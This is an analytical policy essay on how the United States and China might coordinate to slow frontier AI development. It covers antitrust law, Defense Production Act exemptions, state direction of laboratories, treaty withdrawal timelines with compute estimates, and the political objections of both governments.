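The laboratories know far more than officials about how to slow their own work safely, and some of their leaders want to slow it. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to coordinate their pace, outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 30 November both men published further essays urging caution, according to a Turkish report, DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

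AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow development could violate US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts would be suspicious of a pact to hold back better products, because the companies could keep selling their old models while saving the cost of developing new ones. Customers who proved a loss could recover three times the amount, and the Justice Department can prosecute serious cases as crimes.

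Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition and private groups could not overrule it. Laboratories would have a better case for sharing test results or agreeing on security standards, which do not directly limit what they sell. They are also free to lobby together for a law that would slow them all down.

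Congress could exempt a wider agreement from antitrust law, or the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods during the pandemic. To use it for a pause in training, the administration would have to find that the pause served the national defence, and officials would have to supervise the companies' meetings.

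Including Chinese laboratories would raise the question of whether a government had ordered the companies to coordinate. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese manufacturers of vitamin C for fixing prices. The manufacturers admitted coordinating but argued that the Chinese government had required it, and the commerce ministry backed them in court. A jury still awarded damages, which were tripled to about $147 million. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for Chinese law. If Alibaba and OpenAI agreed to limit training, both would be much safer from such lawsuits with a published order from their own governments than with a private request.

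By that point the two governments would have agreed too, and the company agreement would be an annex to their bargain. The annex would still be useful, because the laboratories could settle the details of tests and update them every few months, and rival signatories would have a formal way to complain about one another. But it could not replace the governments' bargain, because a company that never signed could carry on as before, and Meta has already shown little interest in a slowdown.

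### Laboratories under state direction

A government could also take control of its country's AI laboratories and then bargain over the systems it commands, as governments did with nuclear weapons in the Cold War. It could do this without owning the laboratories. In December 1917, during the First World War, the American government took over the running of the railways, paid their owners rent, and handed them back in 1920. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks.

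State direction would greatly simplify the bargain. Washington would no longer need a law for each duty or worry that one of five competitors would cheat. A government official would see every large training run, and a single order could stop them all. The change would be smaller for China, where officials can already tell a laboratory to stop.

Government control of the leading American laboratories could also frighten China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and could provoke China into sabotaging it. They expected a rival to see the project as a bid for permanent dominance. Beijing would have some reason to think so. In September 2026 Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reports in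 *Bessent*. If his department also directed the laboratories, Beijing would find it hard to believe that their work was civilian.

Cheating would probably be harder to detect in a secret project, partly because no domestic competitor would be watching. A foreign government can roughly judge what private laboratories can do from their products and published research, but a secret project would provide neither. Inspections would have to replace them, in the buildings where the military had most reason to refuse entry.

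A US takeover of the AI laboratories might reassure Beijing if it carried out a limit both governments had already signed and inspectors arrived at the same time. If Washington took over the laboratories first and offered talks later, Beijing would have to assume the worst in the meantime. American owners would also demand compensation for companies that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a president who had paid for them would be under pressure to use them.

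### Leaving an agreement

Arms control treaties usually let a country withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty, giving six months' notice in December 2001. Russia could do little about this, but it did not need to respond quickly because American missile defences would take years to build.

AI developers would already have the hardware for a large training run when an agreement ended. If the United States and China each used 5% of their AI chips for one run, that would be 720,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 100,000 for China, based on Epoch AI's figures. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the American run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 40 days and the Chinese run in 289 days. If the limits stopped applying when Washington gave notice, the American model would be finished before the six-month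 notice period ended.

Beijing would therefore want the limits and inspections to continue until the last day of the notice period. It would also want measures that take time to reverse. For instance, owners could store some of their chips under seal or remove the fast connections that let thousands of chips train one model. Such measures would cost American companies more because they have more chips, and those companies would complain to the US government about the cost.

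Leaving a company agreement would be even quicker. A laboratory that had only made a promise could resume training the same day, and if the state had directed laboratories to comply, an order from the president would be enough to end the restrictions. A treaty backed by an American statute would take the longest to leave because the licensing law would stay in force until Congress repealed it, unless the law provided for its own expiry.

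A quarrel over tariffs could also end the existing AI talks, because they take place within the trade negotiations. The trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. On 30 November Washington warned American companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, and Beijing announced its new controls on robots. A warning system for accidents should keep working when relations are bad, and that would be easier if technical staff ran it separately from the trade talks.

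### The case against any limit

Neither government has accepted the four designs' premise that the two countries should slow AI development. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the United States led China by at least a year. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He also said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

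Bessent objects because he blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and thinks the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier and find ways to stop the attacks. This is a strong argument against an American pause that left Chinese developers free to catch up. It is weaker against a joint limit, because defenders could keep using the best existing models while attackers got nothing better. But if outsiders or open-weight developers kept improving their models, the defenders' advantage would shrink every month and the argument would regain some force.

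At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and market conditions should determine the pace, not calls from powerful people with interests at stake. These are advisers' opinions, but they are consistent with the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint that Washington is trying to hold China back.

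The Chinese government also disputes who should write the rules. On 28 September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to have a central role, Xinhua reported. A council of the two governments would not fit well with that position, although Beijing might accept one if the terms were good.

Most specialists expect little for now. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree on. Both sides seem more willing to accept mandatory accident reporting than limits. Gong proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Trump and Xi could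 require these without slowing anything down, and they are expected to meet again in Miami later in December.
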